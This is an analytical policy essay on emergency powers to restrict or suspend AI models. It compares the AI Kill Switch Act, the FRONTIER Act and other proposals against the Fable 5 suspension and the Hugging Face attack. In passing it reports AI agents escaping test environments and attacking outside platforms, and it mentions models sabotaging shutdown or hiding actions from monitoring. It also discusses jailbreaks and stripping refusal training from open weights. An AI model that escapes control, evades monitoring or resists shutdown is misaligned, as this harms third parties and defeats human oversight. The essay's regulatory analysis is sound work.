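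The share can also change too quickly. A bank's reported capital usually declines over months, but a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts on Monday may stop almost none on Tuesday if someone has published a universal jailbreak. A bank's capital and its losses are also both measured in money, so a regulator can compare them directly, whereas nobody knows how much more damage to expect when the share of biology questions a model answers rises from 1% to 4%. Other measures also have problems. The time a skilled team needs to find a bypass depends on the team, and a count of incidents comes too late for the worst dangers.

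Even banking has not solved the last problem. *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits for Congress, found that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both had strong capital measures in 2022, the year before they collapsed in March 2023. Supervisors had identified numerous concerns as early as 2018 but did not escalate them in time. The failures may cost the deposit insurance fund $22.5 billion. GAO wants Congress to add triggers based on problems that can appear before capital falls, such as poor management and a concentration of risky assets. Congress had not done so by February 2026.

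A different part of the banking rules would transfer better to AI. An undercapitalized bank that fails to submit its recovery plan on time faces the restrictions for significantly undercapitalized banks, whatever its capital ratios. An AI authority could likewise impose the next measure automatically when a company misses a reporting deadline, fails a shutdown drill or can't produce the frozen version of its service. The company and the authority can both check whether these failures happened. A company that can't produce its records or stop its own service gives the authority less reason to wait, even though these failures don't show how dangerous the model is.

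### Permission that expires

An authority could require the company to prove at regular intervals that a safeguard still works, so that the authority would not have to prove that it has weakened. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes digitally signed certificates for AI systems, each stating what the system may do, under which conditions and until what date. The authority could suspend or revoke a certificate after a serious incident, or if the system's behaviour changed. Hospitals and insurers could check certificates automatically, so they would learn of a revocation without anyone having to contact them.

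If a certificate expired, the service would stop while the company gathered evidence. Most existing laws instead let the service continue while the authority gathers it.

The main objection to automatic expiry is that it harms users when a test is late. Suppose a certificate ends on 30 June and the only qualified evaluator is three weeks behind. On 1 July, a hospital loses its software although nobody has found a fault in the software. An authority that foresees this may approve the renewal without looking closely, which would defeat the purpose of the certificate.

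Granting one short extension would be fairer if the authority or evaluator caused the delay. If the company caused it, the restrictions could grow in steps, starting with a ban on new customers. These steps would protect existing users for a while, but basing the response on fault would also lead to disputes over who caused the delay. A company might send its documents on the last possible day and blame the evaluator.

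Certificates also need the measure that AI still lacks. Saparning would score each system from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing, and approve it only if every score reached a threshold. He defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so the rule makes sense only if a higher risk score means less risk. It is also unclear how an evaluator could distinguish an alignment score of 70 from one of 75.

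The idea suits a narrow product better than a general-purpose model. Saparning himself would assess a system for a particular use in a particular place, such as a hospital in the EU. An evaluator can test a surgery-scheduling tool against a clear purpose, and the hospital can plan for the expiry date. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has no single purpose to test it against, and its provider may change it every week.

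### A first measure for each kind of weakening

Without an agreed ratio or certificate, an authority can still decide in advance which measure to try first. The table applies when the authority has the necessary legal power and enough time to try the milder measure first. If the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible, the authority should start with the stronger measure and relax it as test results arrive. Either way, the order should state which test the company must pass for the restriction to end.

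| What weakened the guarantee | First measure | Next measure | Reason to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone found a new jailbreak | Tighten the classifier for the affected requests | Limit the affected function to vetted users | Reworded attacks still get through |
| An update or new setting weakened a safeguard | Return to the earlier version or setting | Suspend the updated service | The earlier version is also unsafe, or the company can't run it |
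| New uses or greater abilities outgrew the safeguard | Require new tests and a stronger safeguard by a date | Switch off the affected function | The company misses the date, or the tests confirm the danger |
| Agents exceeded their instructions | Switch off the tools they used to do it | Suspend all use of the model in agents | The agents find another way |
| The company lowered its written promise | Order a report on what will change in practice | Require the company to keep or restore the old safeguard | Tests show that protection has fallen |

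## Models and copies that an order cannot reach

An order to restore a classifier or suspend a model works only if the company controls the copies in use and has to obey the authority. A company that has published a model's weights no longer controls the copies, and a company abroad may be able to ignore the order. A company can easily switch off a prototype in its own laboratory, but most existing laws deal with products on sale.

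### What survives a withdrawal

Even if the European Commission asks a provider to recall an open-weight model, copies people have already downloaded stay in use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or improve the safeguards.

The only protections that stay with a downloaded copy are those inside the model, mainly refusal training. AISI says people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* judges that such protections can probably be removed from every open-weight model. Researchers know less about which protections last longest, because earlier studies used such different attacks and measures that their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) aims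 to fix this by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Until outsiders have tested a particular model this way, an authority should give little weight to the developer's claim that its safeguards will survive further training.

Many users don't have to remove any safeguards. GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI (2026) reported only that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, so the result probably depends on the questions. An authority that can act only when a guarantee weakens also has no case against a developer that promised few safeguards.

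### How much time a suspension buys

Open models are less capable than the best closed ones, so suspending a closed model can keep its abilities away from attackers for a while. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released in April, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index of general capability, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier.

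AISI put the gap in cyberattack skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long attacks against a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other Chinese model AISI tested, was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 in the network attacks.

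Later and independent estimates are similar. The Decoder reports Lyptus Research's figure of 5.7 months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap is widening again. The true gap may be larger than all of these estimates, since *How far behind are open models*, on the LessWrong forum, finds that it is almost twice what public tests show.

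The gap starts when the closed model reaches the market, so a later suspension delays attackers for less time. If an open equivalent takes six months to appear, suspending the closed model two months after release makes attackers wait four months. Suspending it after seven months doesn't delay them at all. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so by AISI's figures a lasting suspension could have kept its abilities scarce until between October 2026 and January 2027. However, AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the sudden jump in cyber capability that two closed models made in April.

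Defenders can use those months to repair their software, but they may have to work faster than usual. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A few months would help less against biological weapons, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

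### What an authority can still order

An authority could order Hugging Face and similar sites to remove an open model. This would stop casual users and anyone who had not yet downloaded it. People who already had the files could still share them directly or upload them to a site in another country, so removal is most useful in the first hours after publication.

Duties on cloud companies would probably achieve more, because the largest models need expensive hardware. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter, so most users have to rent machines or pay a company to run it for them. The authority could order cloud companies to stop offering the model as a ready-made service and easily check that they had stopped.

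A copy that a customer has uploaded privately is much harder for a cloud company to find. The company could search for the cryptographic fingerprint of the published files, but any retraining changes the fingerprint, and a more thorough search would mean inspecting customers' private data. According to Al Bayan, California's November report on AI safety acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Duties on cloud companies also become less useful over time. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the frontier's performance within a year.

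Limits on commercial use would work on businesses with something to lose, but criminals would ignore them. They suit a danger that reaches people through products, such as a companion app that encourages its users' delusions. A warning to deployers is weaker still, though easy to issue. It might persuade a hospital to put its own classifier in front of the model or switch to another one, which would protect the hospital's patients but would not affect an attacker's private copy.

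### Providers in other countries

Closing one market to a foreign provider seldom stops the service elsewhere, as with the national blocks on Grok. The American government has closed only part of its market to DeepSeek. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove the company's products and other companies' software built on DeepSeek's models. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026) notes that the order became public only in October, did not give the evidence behind it and did not restrict commercial use.

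The US government could go further by adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had not done so by mid-October. A listing might slow the development of later models, but it would not remove copies of existing ones.

The developer's own government has more influence, especially before the weights are public. In October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft's thresholds include 10²⁶ computing operations in training, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models. The computing threshold is about 17 times the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch estimates were used to train Moonshot's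 open Kimi K2.5. The draft would not restrict access through websites and programming interfaces, so foreigners could keep using Chinese models that way, and the providers could still switch them off.

Companies began changing their releases while the rules were still in draft. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities. The companies had another reason for caution, since the security firm CrowdStrike had just found that hackers were using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

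Other governments can't rely on Beijing to do this for them. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks China increasingly sees cyber-capable models as strategic assets, which is a reason to keep them at home but not necessarily to make them safe. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argued in August that the leadership wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

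### When one country's order cuts off everyone

The order against Fable 5 had the opposite problem, because it cut off customers far beyond the country that issued it. The EU said the episode further underlined "Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026). A spokesman said the Commission was assessing Anthropic's statement, which suggests that the US government had not briefed the EU in advance.

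A worldwide stop can be the right response to a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks, since an attacker in one country can target a hospital in another. But foreign governments will find the stop hard to accept if they can't see the evidence. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that countries now have a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive partners. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) relays a similar warning from CNBC.

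By October, Chinese suppliers looked less dependable too. Shivam writes that the draft export controls could create uncertainty for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off foreign users, though it isn't doing so now. Users who already have the weights are safer, because neither government can take the files away. AISI counts this as a benefit of open models, though it also means nobody can recall a dangerous one.

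Governments have since agreed to talk more about AI incidents, but not to enforce each other's orders. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the United States and China would hold their first meeting by November. On 11 November, Report, an Azerbaijani news agency, quoted Bessent as saying that the two countries were still creating a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents, and that they intended to share methods for testing models before release.

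The channel may have little information to pass on. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, by Lee and Hedlin, points out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that several Chinese agencies share the job of supervising AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Even a working channel would therefore only let one government warn the other and ask it to act.

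### Models that nobody has released

Models not on sale caused several of the most serious incidents of 2026 and carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The danger remains when a government runs the tests. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of an environment run by UK AISI, although it didn't try to breach other companies' websites.

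A developer can stop an internal model more easily than a public one, because every copy should be on machines the developer owns or rents and no customers depend on the model. But an outside authority may not know about the model or may have no power over it. The Commission, for example, could struggle to use the AI Act against a prototype that isn't on the European market. The FTC's power over deceptive practices is also poorly suited to this case, since a company may have told consumers nothing about its internal experiments.

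California's SB 53, as passed by the Legislature, requires large developers to tell the state about their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. The state keeps these reports confidential and has no power to stop the use they describe.

Newsom's expert panel wants companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, CalMatters reports. It also wants the state to have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. An authority that could act only on deployed models would be too late to impose such a cap, because the model designs its successor before there is anything to deploy.

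### Whether powers before release amount to licensing

If nobody can recall published weights, and models still in internal use can attack outsiders, an authority needs some power to act before release. Moonshot, for example, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. The two institutes had finished their first tests four days before the planned date, but neither had the power to delay publication.

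An authority with the power to delay publication of Kimi K3's weights might reasonably have decided that the added danger was too small to justify using it. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models on sale succeeded in six or seven. In another test, it never achieved the most severe kind of software break-in, while the leading models did so in about half of the 41 tasks.

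Opponents reply that a power to stop releases amounts to licensing, because no company would launch an important model without first checking that the authority had no objection. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that regulatory capture, in which an industry's dominant companies bend the rules in their favour, could allow only a few models to win approval. It adds that any such system should at least be predictable. DeepLearning.AI's Andrew Ng sits on the board of Amazon, whose report set off the Fable 5 order, but small developers would have the same worry.

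One proposed California ballot initiative comes close to licensing. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, a new commission would certify frontier AI companies each year and could change or revoke their certifications. The commission could also delay an expansion of a model's capabilities, but only in limited circumstances and subject to deadlines.

A power to delay is narrower than a power to license if the law keeps the two distinct. A company that needs a licence has to wait until the authority agrees, while a company subject to a delay can go ahead when the period ends unless the authority has given reasons for stopping it. The difference would largely disappear if the authority could renew the delay indefinitely or get what it wanted through informal requests, as the White House did when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6.

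The case for review before release is strongest for the weights of very capable models, because no later order can undo their publication. It is weaker for a model that stays on the company's servers, where the authority can suspend it if a safeguard fails. A law could therefore require a short waiting period before developers publish weights, set separate rules for risky internal use, and rely on powers to intervene after release for everything else. Open developers would object that this burdens them more than their closed rivals, whose models are more capable. The waiting period would also bind only the developers a country can reach, so if the United States delayed an American open model for a month, Americans could still download a Chinese one in the meantime.

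## Writing an emergency power: trigger, notice, review and expiry

No American law written for AI lets an official suspend a dangerous model, so the Commerce Department stretched export law when it acted against Fable 5. At least six proposals would create such a power. They differ most over whether the government should act first and justify itself afterwards, or get a judge's approval before anyone loses access. Two House bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, set out detailed procedures for emergency orders, and whether an order is possible at all could depend on a few words in each bill.

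### Six proposals, none of them law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a model after a serious incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise, a member will have to reintroduce it, though Lieu will by then be one of the leaders of a Democratic House.

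The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would give the Secretary of Commerce a broader power. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. In November, Trahan outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but she had not published its text by the 26th.

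The bill's list of subjects that states may not regulate does not include emergency shutdowns. If Congress passed the original version, California could perhaps still create its own shutdown power, but it would lose many of the reports and audits it would use to decide when to order a shutdown.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms from a Reuters report in September, when no text was public and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would get. Anthropic has privately shared its own draft with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could act under that draft, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

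*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks" and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reported in November that the bill was still in committee.

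California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 18 November, recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor Newsom has since asked legislators to turn his panel's advice into law within 30 days.

The first table compares how an order would begin under each proposal.

| Proposal | Who decides | Which models | Trigger | Notice to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
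| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Those that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology the year before | A serious incident has already occurred outside testing | None required |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including models in internal use | An "imminent catastrophic risk" to more than 50 people or over $1 billion of property | Notice and a chance to repair the fault, unless the danger is too urgent |
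| Senate draft | The federal government | The most advanced | The government judges the model unsafe | Not public |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Those of the largest developers | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Depends on the court's procedure |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new federal department | Superintelligence and other advanced models | Dangerous capabilities | Not in the sponsors' summary |
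| California's report | State officials | Powerful models | An emergency | An order could take effect at once |

The second table covers what would happen after an order.

| Proposal | Role of a court | When the order ends | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An appeals court can review the order if the company asks within 60 days | No end date | $20 million a day | In a House committee |
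| FRONTIER Act | Almost none until Commerce issues a final order | After 45 days if provisional, or 90 days if final, with renewals | $10 million per violation per day; ten years in prison for wilful violations | In a House committee |
| Senate draft | The company can challenge a decision | Not public | Not public | Under negotiation in September |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge must approve the order first | Not public | Not public | Private draft |
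| Sanders–Casar bill | Not in the sponsors' summary | The ban on superintelligence is permanent | 20 years in prison; closure of the company | In committee |
| California's report | Review after the order | Not in the governor's summary | Not in the governor's summary | Recommendation, with legislation drafted |

### What has to happen before an order

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS must determine that an incident has already occurred. The incident could be a model sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. It could also be unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. This list suits AI agents that escape control, but it does little for a weakened safeguard, because DHS might have to wait until someone had used the model to kill people.

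The revenue test may also exclude the newest models. A company is covered if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the specific model, Fable 5 would have been exempt in June 2026, since it earned nothing in 2025. If it means all of the company's large models, Anthropic would have been covered. DHS could settle this when it writes the detailed rules, but a company that received an order before then could dispute whether it was covered.

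The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce act on a risk, which makes the Act far more useful when a safeguard weakens. The risk must come from help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, from certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that evades control. Commerce could also write a narrow order that restricts one use or one group of customers, or that forbids a use only while a particular safeguard is missing. If a provider loosened a classifier, for example, the order might bar the model from answering advanced biology questions until the provider restores the old setting.

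However, the bill's central definition is loose. An "imminent catastrophic risk" is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of great harm. Commerce could argue that a risk is "present" if it exists today, even if the harm might be years away. A court would probably read "imminent" more narrowly, but the definition lets the government argue otherwise.

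The wording also leaves unclear whether a company can defend its model by showing that rivals sell equally dangerous ones. A model's help with a weapon counts only if that help "is not publicly available", so a company could point to a rival's public model. But the bill's exception for public information applies only if a similar version is available from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broad, general-purpose AI model. This suggests that the drafters did not want companies to use one AI model to excuse another. Anthropic defended Fable 5 mainly by comparing it with other models, so a court would probably have to resolve this question in the first contested case.

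Anthropic's draft has a similar threshold, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories recently disclosed caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A request to the court could still succeed, because the test concerns foreseeable harm, but the government would find its case harder to prove because it could not point to a comparable disaster.

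Perez argues that a law on stopping AI has to settle who may give the order, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. The FRONTIER Act would give a formal role to independent verification organisations, private assessors licensed by Commerce. One that found an imminent catastrophic risk at a very large developer would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill's emergency procedure gives victims no such role, although Hugging Face noticed the attack on it before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible.

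### Order first, or persuade a judge first

The case for ordering a suspension before holding a hearing is that a company can restore a model if the order was mistaken, but nobody can take back a dangerous answer once an attacker has it. American law has long accepted this reasoning. In 1908, the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago could seize and destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing because the owner could sue afterwards.

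People who want a judge involved before an emergency order takes effect can cite the Fable 5 order. It cut off every customer within hours, and the government withdrew it before any court could rule on whether it was lawful. A right to sue afterwards helps an AI company less if its customers have already moved to a competitor. The emergency provisions of the two House bills also don't provide compensation for a mistaken order.

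The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a power over medical devices that combines the two approaches. Under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency must first find a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm to health. It then orders the company to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The FDA must offer the company an informal hearing within ten days. If the hearing shows the grounds were inadequate, the FDA must cancel the order.

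The FDA can require a recall only after offering that hearing. It cannot order the company to take devices back from individual patients, or from hospitals if removing the devices would be riskier than leaving them there. It rarely uses the power because most manufacturers recall dangerous devices voluntarily.

An AI law could copy this sequence, but the first step would have to be milder to give the company the same protection. Pacemakers already in patients keep working after the manufacturer stops shipping new ones, but every customer loses an AI model as soon as its provider stops serving it. The first order could therefore require the provider to restore an earlier classifier or switch off one function, and the authority could suspend the whole service after a hearing. The authority would still need the power to suspend the whole service immediately if no partial measure could contain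 the danger.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that an agency can have this power and still hesitate. A Lion Air flight crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and the European Union followed the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft by emergency order on 13 March, after new evidence from the crash site and better satellite data suggested that the two flights had behaved alike.

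The FAA could ground the 737 MAX without a judge's permission or notice to Boeing, so its delay came from how it read the evidence. It had two wrecks and two flight paths to compare. An official who suspects that a classifier has weakened will usually have less evidence, so an agency could wait too long or shut down a harmless model.

Under the ordinary federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if sworn evidence clearly shows immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. If Anthropic's draft keeps this procedure, going to a judge might delay the government by a day. Producing sworn technical evidence overnight would be harder, but an agency that cannot do so has a weak case for cutting off access for millions of people.

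Anthropic is the only company whose model the government has suspended, so it has an obvious interest in the stricter procedure. Its proposal would still work for most weakened safeguards, because the danger usually grows over days or weeks. It would be too slow if a universal jailbreak for biological weapons were spreading on a Saturday night. The best compromise would let an agency order a short suspension that lapses unless the agency justifies it to a judge within about a week.

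The FRONTIER Act doesn't provide that check. A company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary can designate an officer to run the hearing, but must disclose the information behind the order and prove that the evidence is adequate. Courts can review the evidence only after Commerce issues a final order. Before then, they can consider only constitutional claims against the law or the Secretary's position under it. If Commerce lets the provisional order lapse after 45 days, no court ever reviews the evidence behind it.

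The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies a faster but more limited review. A company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. DHS has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request counts as refused. The company can also go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, though the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

### The proposals applied to Fable 5 and Hugging Face

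The table gives the likely result if each proposal had been law in the summer of 2026.

| Proposal | Fable 5 bypass | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably no order, since researchers found the bypass in testing | Unclear, because the attack began in a test |
| FRONTIER Act | An order the same day, with no court review of the evidence for up to 45 days | An order once OpenAI had identified its agents, if Commerce could show a large enough risk |
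| Senate draft | Unclear, because the model was already on sale | Unclear, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model |
| Anthropic's draft | Only if a judge accepted that the risk was catastrophic | The same, and only if the draft covers internal use |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Probably an order to modify or disable the model; the sponsors' summary gives no timetable or review | The same |
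| California's report | An immediate order if officials declared an emergency, with review afterwards | The same, if the power covers unreleased models |

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could still have acted against Fable 5 on 12 June, the day after Amazon's warning, with only a preliminary determination. Officials had already spent hours talking to Anthropic, so they could hardly have claimed there was no time for notice, although they might have argued that those talks counted as notice. The order would have had to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would be enough. Congress would have received a copy by 15 June.

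The hearing might not have helped Anthropic much, because if the company had applied on 12 June, Commerce would have had until 12 July to decide, but the real order ended on 30 June. A separate request to rescind the order would have required an answer within 14 days, by 26 June. The main gain would have been written reasons. The public would have waited longer for them, because Commerce must publish final orders and its reasons for lifting any order, but need not publish provisional orders.

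The bill would also stop the government from using another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This looks like a direct response to the Fable 5 episode, but it might not have blocked the actual order. Commerce's letter relied on emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, which the department could have said were separate grounds from catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have answered that the real reason was the risk of cyberattacks, and the bill covers orders based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk.

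The AI Kill Switch Act excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", which probably describes what Amazon's researchers were doing. If a group linked to China had also used the bypass, as some officials feared, the exclusion would not have covered that use. But DHS would still have had to argue that a model which obeys a malicious user is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. That would have been a weak argument, because the bill seems to have been written for runaway models.

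Anthropic's draft would have put the government's evidence before a judge. Anthropic could have replied that weaker models found the same flaws, and CAISI's researchers might have testified that the original safeguards were strong. The government would probably have struggled to show a near-term risk of a billion dollars in damage, unless it had evidence it has never made public.

None of the proposals would have produced a useful order during the Hugging Face attack. A FRONTIER Act order must name the developer, and OpenAI did not identify the agents as its own until a week after the attack ended. Commerce could then have barred OpenAI from running the models again until it had a more secure test environment.

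The attack fits part of the FRONTIER Act's definition, because the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. It is uncertain whether the potential harm was large enough. Commerce would have had to conclude, and perhaps later convince a court, that another escape could foreseeably cause more than $1 billion in damage or harm more than 50 people. The involvement of about 700 agents in the attack would have helped its case.

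Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after this attack, but the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast lists this as an open question. The bill excludes red-teaming, which it defines as testing in a controlled environment, and DHS could have argued that the test stopped being controlled when the agents broke out. OpenAI could have replied that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. It may also have mattered that the company had no outside customers for the prototype behind most of the attack. A clearer bill would exclude only what happens inside the test environment.

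Perez proposes letting the authority order a stop at the infrastructure level, for example by telling a cloud company to cut off the machines an agent is using. This power could have been useful before anyone knew who was responsible. Hugging Face stopped its attacker without knowing where the attack came from, but a hospital or a small business might not be able to. The same machines may also serve innocent customers, so such an order should expire even sooner than one against a developer.

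### Public criteria, written findings and a 30-day limit

The Atlantic Council responded to the Fable 5 order with proposals that would constrain any agency with the emergency power. The government would publish the capabilities that trigger a review, the severity that separates a repairable bug from an emergency, the notice period and the appeal process. Before suspending a widely used model, it would have to write a finding of "broad, ongoing harm". It would send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewal.

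Public criteria would help companies prepare and let outsiders judge whether the government had followed its own rules. But the criteria might also show attackers which weaknesses the government considers most serious. The government can avoid most of that risk by publishing a description of the kind of danger and keeping the test questions secret.

Requiring "broad, ongoing harm" is a mistake, at least if the government must apply it literally. Nobody has publicly shown that the Fable 5 bypass harmed anyone, and the Hugging Face attack was over before the government knew whom to restrain. The government also couldn't act on a loosened classifier until misuse had occurred. The finding should instead cover serious harm that is happening or likely to happen soon, and give the evidence for each.

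The 30-day limit would have restricted how long the government could use the Fable 5 suspension to bargain with Anthropic. It would not have ended the suspension any earlier, since the suspension lasted less than three weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act's looser limits, a provisional order and a final one could together last 135 days before Commerce had to make a new finding. Renewals have no overall limit, but each needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

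An expiry date could let a dangerous model return because an official missed a deadline or the evidence was slow to arrive. The 737 MAX suggests that renewal can deal with this risk. The aircraft stayed grounded for 616 days under an order without a fixed end date. Under the FRONTIER Act's timetable, the FAA would have needed a provisional order, a final order and six renewals. That is reasonable paperwork for such a long grounding, and the agency would have had to explain every three months why the aircraft was still unsafe.

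### What a company must show before a model returns

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after approving a detailed set of repairs. It had published its draft terms for comment, and its own pilots had flown the modified aircraft. The flight-control software had relied on a single sensor in both crashes, and Boeing rewrote it to compare two. Airlines had to install the new software, separate certain wires, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before using it again. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of certifying each new 737 MAX as fit to fly.

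Other countries made their own decisions. The European regulator approved the aircraft's return in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. A suspended AI model could likewise return in the United States while remaining unavailable elsewhere.

Two features of the FAA's terms are worth copying: they addressed the faults that had made the aircraft dangerous, and Boeing did not have the final say on whether it had fixed them. But AI companies can't wait 20 months for every repair, and tests of AI safeguards go out of date faster than tests of aircraft wiring.

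Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce must lift an order when the company meets the order's conditions or when the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This is a good rule because it would make it harder to keep a model offline to extract promises about future models, like those Anthropic had to make before Fable 5 came back. However, Commerce writes the conditions, so it could include such promises from the start. A better bill would limit the conditions to addressing the danger that justified the order.

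The AI Kill Switch Act has no procedure for returning a model to service. DHS must check that the company has obeyed the order, but it doesn't have to check whether a repair works or lift the order if it does. A company that needed three months to fix a model would by then have missed both the 48-hour deadline for reconsideration and the 60-day deadline for going to court, and would have to rely on DHS choosing to lift the order.

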